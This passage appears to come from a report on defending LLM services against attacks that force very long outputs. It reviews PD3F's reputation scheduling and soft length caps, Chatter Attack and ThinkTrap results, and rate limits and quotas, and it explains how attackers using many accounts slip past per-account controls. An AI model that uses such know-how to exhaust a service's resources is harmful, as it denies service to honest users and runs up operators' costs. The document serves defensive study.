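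If the service charges for long outputs, someone who values the answer is barely affected, but victims of planted text also have to pay. Human review is practical only for a small number of flags. Sivaroopan and colleagues suggest it for the rare prompts that use up the guard model's token budget.

### Queues and reputation in PD3F

PD3F combines delay with shortening. The server keeps a separate queue for each user and handles the requests within a queue in order of arrival. Before each round, it selects as many users as it can serve at once, starting with those with the highest reputation scores, and answers the next request from each. An attacker who sends 50 requests therefore fills only one queue, and everyone else's requests can go ahead.

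All users start with the same score. After each request, the server changes the score by an amount that depends on the consumption index, I_c, and on γ, a constant that the operator chooses:

- If both parts of the Resource Index are normal, the score rises by γ ÷ I_c, so requests that use less computation earn more.
- If only one is normal, the score falls by γ.
- If neither is normal, the score falls by γ × I_c.
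- If the server hasn't served a user for a long time, that user's score rises by a fraction of γ, but not above the initial score.

Zhang and colleagues also set a ceiling to stop scores from growing without limit. When a user's score passes a set multiple of the initial score, it drops to γ below the initial score. A long run of ordinary requests can therefore eventually leave a long-standing user with a lower score than a new one. The paper gives no values for γ, the ceiling or the rate of recovery, so it is hard to know how severe the penalties were.

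### A length cap that depends on reputation

The reputation score also sets a soft cap on the length of each answer:

Cap = minimum + (current score ÷ initial score) × (system limit − minimum)

The minimum cap is twice the average output length. If the average is 250 tokens and the system limit is 4,096, a user with half the initial score has a cap of 500 + 0.5 × 3,596, or about 2,300 tokens. A 3,000-token report would lose about 700 tokens from the end. To receive the whole report, the user would need about 70 percent of the initial score.

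A single long report can push an honest user below that level. The next table uses invented values for the initial score (100) and γ (5). It also assumes that both indices count as abnormal for the report, as they do for the attack. Each user sends the same kind of request three times in a row.

| Request | Report writer's score beforehand | Tokens received | Attacker's score beforehand | Tokens received |
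|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 3,000 | 100 | 4,096 |
| Second | 43.5 | 2,064 | 23 | 1,327 |
| Third | 4.6 | 665 | −2 | About 500 |

The system treats the two users almost alike. By the third request, the report writer gets less than a quarter of a report. If the writer instead sent average requests after the first report, each would add five points, and six would be enough for another full report. Likewise, 16 average requests after the first attack would restore the attacker's initial score and allow another 4,096-token output.

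Opening a new account is even easier, and Sivaroopan and colleagues object to PD3F on these grounds. They add that catching one user doesn't stop another from sending the same prompt. In the example, an attacker with 100 accounts could send one prompt from each and never face a reduced cap. The report writer probably has only one account and would receive the full penalty.

### How the cap ends an answer

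The cap is soft. Once the output passes it, the server raises the model's score for the end-of-sequence token, which makes the model more likely to stop, rather than cutting the output off at a fixed token.

The adjustment uses two kinds of evidence. One is repetition: the server counts how often the most common token has appeared since the cap, and a higher count favours stopping. The other is d, the average gap so far between the highest-scoring token and the end-of-sequence token. If k is the number of tokens past the cap, Zhang and colleagues print the formula as:

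New end score = (η × d − d ÷ k) × (old end score + repetition term)

The constant η controls how strongly the server pushes the model toward ending an output. In tests with the smaller Llama model, values between 1/32 and 1/8 made attack outputs end near caps of 1,000 and 1,500 tokens, and larger values ended them sooner.

The printed formula may not work reliably on other models. Its first bracket is negative until k reaches 1/η, which is eight tokens when η is 1/8. Multiplying the end score by a negative number raises it only if it was below zero. But a language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores, so the sign of any particular score is arbitrary. Adding a steadily growing amount to the end score would avoid the problem.

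Even a cap that works as intended doesn't make the model plan a shorter answer. The model begins a 3,000-token report as usual, and the cap pushes it to stop while it still has sections to write. The user may get a text that ends on a complete sentence but has no conclusion.

### Throughput under attack

In their load tests, Zhang and colleagues sent the server 50 benign requests and, judging by the reported totals, ten attacks. They compared PD3F with two common ways of ordering requests: first-come, first-served and round robin, which takes one request from each user in turn.

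In most tests, PD3F completed benign requests at more than four times the rate of first-come, first-served scheduling and more than twice the rate of round robin. The largest gain was under the AutoDoS attack, where benign throughput was nearly 500 percent higher than with first-come, first-served. Total processing time fell to roughly half.

They also removed each part of the defense in turn. The table compares benign requests completed per minute with reputation-based scheduling and with round robin in its place. It also compares total time with and without the soft cap.

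| Model and attack | Benign requests per minute, round robin | With reputation | Total time without the cap (seconds) | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, AutoDoS | 0.82 | 1.71 | 12,776 | 5,468 |
| Llama 8B, GCG-DoS | 2.19 | 2.92 | 4,039 | 1,542 |
| Llama 8B, P-DoS | 2.60 | 3.67 | 4,648 | 1,857 |
| Llama 70B, AutoDoS | 0.09 | 0.26 | 67,943 | 18,758 |
| Llama 70B, GCG-DoS | 0.22 | 0.39 | 10,447 | 7,780 |
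| Llama 70B, P-DoS | 0.30 | 0.41 | 31,061 | 10,175 |

Both parts help. Scheduling lets benign users go first, and the cap reduces the work itself, by between 26 and 72 percent.

The paper defines benign throughput as benign requests completed divided by total time. By that definition it can't exceed overall throughput, but for AutoDoS on the smaller Llama model the paper reports 1.71 benign requests per minute and only 0.66 requests per minute overall. The clock for the benign figure probably stopped when the last benign request finished. That is a reasonable measure of what users experience, but it means PD3F can raise the figure just by moving the attacks to the end of the queue.

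The gains would also be smaller on most real services. Zhang and colleagues had the test server handle one request at a time to make the defense as effective as possible. Under first come, first served, each attack therefore blocked every request behind it. A server that uses continuous batching gains less from reordering requests unless its memory is full.

Attackers were also very common in the tests. The advantage was greatest when two users in five were attackers, and the smallest share tested was two in 22, or 9 percent. If only 0.1 percent of requests are attacks, most of the benefit disappears, but honest people who need long answers still receive lower caps.

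### The cost when nobody attacks

The table shows how long the server took to answer the same number of benign requests with no attackers present.

| Model | First come, first served (seconds) | Round robin | PD3F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 413 | 313 | 351 |
| Llama 70B | 4,750 | 4,807 | 7,916 |
| Mistral-7B | 441 | 489 | 465 |
| Qwen 7B | 532 | 514 | 483 |
| Qwen 14B | 870 | 802 | 721 |
| Qwen 72B | 3,815 | 3,252 | 3,070 |

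On the larger Llama model, PD3F took 67 percent longer than first come, first served, and throughput fell from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per minute. Zhang and colleagues describe the three methods as comparable and don't explain this result. On the other five models, PD3F was between 20 percent faster and 5 percent slower than first come, first served.

Much of this variation is probably chance. When a server handles one request at a time, changing the order can't change the total work, so first come, first served and round robin should take equally long, but their times differ by up to 32 percent. The slowdown on Llama 70B is about twice that, so it may be real, but an operator would want to see it repeated. If the faster times on other models are real, they must come from shorter answers, so the cap may have cut some benign answers short.

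Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PD3F makes answers less accurate, using 100 questions from each of three datasets (GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU) on three models. Average accuracy rose from 62 to 72 percent on Llama 8B but fell from 63 to 59 percent on Mistral-7B and from 77 to 73 percent on Qwen 7B. They conclude that the defense does not reduce accuracy, apart from sampling fluctuations.

The samples are too small to establish that. For one dataset, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two independent samples of 100 is about 14 percentage points when accuracy is near 60 percent. For an average over three datasets, it is about 7 points. These margins would be somewhat narrower if both runs used the same questions. The 4-point drops on Mistral and Qwen could be chance or a true loss of as much as 11 points. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72 to 90 percent. That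 gain is too large to attribute to chance and hard to attribute to a defense against overload, so something else may have differed between the two runs.

Like the detection tests, this check used questions that need only short answers. The cap never falls far below twice the average output, so it would rarely affect those answers.

### PD3F against a reasoning attack

Miao and colleagues tested PD3F separately, as one of three defenses against their Chatter Attack. The table shows the results for GSM8K problems on R1-7b. The other two defenses, CCoT and CoD, instruct the model to be concise.

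| Condition | Average output (tokens) | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defense | 424 | 4.7 | 99.4% |
| Attack, no defense | 13,346 | 105.4 | 70.4% |
| Attack, PD3F | 6,698 | 55.9 | 55.9% |
| Attack, CCoT | 7,809 | 61.3 | 25.3% |
| Attack, CoD | 5,088 | 43.2 | 34.6% |

PD3F halved the attack's output, but it was still 16 times the normal length. The system limit of 16,384 tokens may be part of the reason. With a normal average of 424 tokens, a user at half the initial score would have a cap of about 8,600, so they could still cause a lot of wasted reasoning. Miao and colleagues don't report what scores or penalties they used.

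The drop in accuracy from 70.4 to 55.9 percent matters when the attack reaches the model through planted text, because the person who asked the question is then a victim too, and the shortened reasoning made a correct answer less likely. PD3F preserved more correct answers than the instructions to be concise did. PD3F again nearly halved the output on the harder MATH-500 problems, but accuracy was already so low under attack that it hardly changed.

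PD3F's developers had tested it only against older attacks, so these results are useful evidence of how well it works against a newer one. The results don't show how it affects benign reasoning, because Miao and colleagues applied the defenses only to attacked questions.

### Limits that services already use

Miao and colleagues also tested more familiar controls on a simulated service. A request arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. One in ten was an attack, and the rest were light requests from 200 benign accounts. The attacker had 20 accounts spread over five network addresses. The table gives two figures for controls they tested against both an attacker with a single account or address and one who rotated among several.

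| Defense | Setting | Average requests running at once | Wait for first token (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 2.2 | 22.4 |
| Attack, no defense | | 17.4 | 40.1 |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 |
| Rate limit | 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute per user | 16.4 | 42.9 |
| Priority by reputation | Account age, past output lengths and violations | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| Early termination | Signs of self-doubt, or length | 26.0 | 68.0 |
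| Spending cap | $5 per account, or about 100,000 output tokens | 13.2 single, 15.6 rotating | 33.3 single, 53.8 rotating |
| Address blocking | Ten minutes, after three outputs in a row above 5,000 tokens | 7.4 single, 19.3 rotating | 36.8 single, 43.8 rotating |

Some controls failed because the attacker used many accounts. About 100 attacks over 20 accounts is five per account, or one every ten minutes, far below a limit of 20 requests a minute. If each attack used the 10,000 to 15,000 tokens that Miao and colleagues report, each account would use at most 75,000 tokens and never reach its spending cap.

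Priority by reputation had the shortest wait for a first token of any defense the researchers tested, close to the wait with no attack. They consider it ineffective because the attacks still run, but it works by putting other users first, so the number of attacks still running is a poor measure of its success. It would also put a new customer, or one who always needs long answers, at the back of the queue.

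Some of the other figures are hard to explain. A single account should exhaust its spending cap after seven to ten of the 100 attacks, yet the number of running requests fell only from 17.4 to 13.2. Early termination made the load worse than having no defense. Miao and colleagues suggest that later attacks quickly took up the freed capacity, but requests arrived at a fixed rate, so stopping some early should have left less work. Small differences in the table probably mean little.

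The test also provides little evidence about harm to users. The attack delayed the first token by 18 milliseconds, which nobody would notice, and the GPU cache was only about 17 percent full. Because all the benign requests were light, the test couldn't measure how often each control would block an honest user with a long request.

### Giving every request a turn

A service can also delay long requests without deciding who is an attacker. One such scheduler gives each request an allowance, such as 1,024 tokens. When a request uses up its allowance, the server pauses it, stores its state and moves it behind the others.

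This method protected the service against ThinkTrap in the test mentioned earlier, in which a server with eight AI processors received ten attack prompts a minute. A detector that looked for repeated four-token sequences slowed generation from the start, and the service still collapsed after dozens of attack prompts.

Turn-taking has no false positives in the usual sense because it delays all long requests alike. The 3,000-token report takes three turns, with two interruptions, while the median olympiad answer in the replays by Shi and colleagues takes 17 turns. The pauses are short on a quiet server but add up on a busy one. Legitimate mathematical and planning tasks slowed down considerably in the ThinkTrap test. Turn-taking is also weaker against several attackers at once, since their requests fill the queue between turns.

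A low output limit would be a much blunter alternative. On the small server with four consumer graphics cards, a limit of 1,024 tokens barely reduced ThinkTrap's effect, and 256 tokens still left the service noticeably slower. The service stayed stable only with a limit of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is too short for most uses of a chatbot.

### Choosing quotas and alerts

Token quotas and spending caps limit the damage from attacks that detectors miss. In its guidance on unbounded consumption, OWASP recommends rate limits, user quotas, timeouts, and a design that keeps part of the service working under heavy load. It is difficult to choose a quota that doesn't penalize honest users.

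The 100,000-token allowance in the test by Miao and colleagues would cover 400 average answers of 250 tokens or 33 of the long reports, but only one to six of the molecular simulation tasks that Claude agents carried out in the study described earlier. A developer could use up the allowance in a morning. An operator can make this less disruptive by warning users before they run out and letting them buy more.

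A company that pays for its visitors' tokens should also not rely on one cap for the whole chatbot. That cap would protect its budget, but an attacker could reach it and take the chatbot offline for everyone. A smaller allowance for each visitor makes this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could still do it.

Requiring several long outputs in a row before raising an alert protects people who only occasionally need a long output. Suppose 2 percent of a coding agent's steps produce more than 5,000 tokens, roughly in line with the *TraceLab* figures for Claude. If the lengths are independent, the chance that any given run of three steps triggers the ten-minute block is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But a student working through olympiad problems might need more than 5,000 tokens for almost every answer and be blocked after the third.

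Before turning on such a rule, an operator can run it on past traffic without acting on the alerts, to see which accounts it would have blocked and how many belong to regular customers. If most belong to students, translators or developers with an established history, the operator can raise the threshold for those accounts or replace the block with a delay. The operator can't judge every case from the logs alone.
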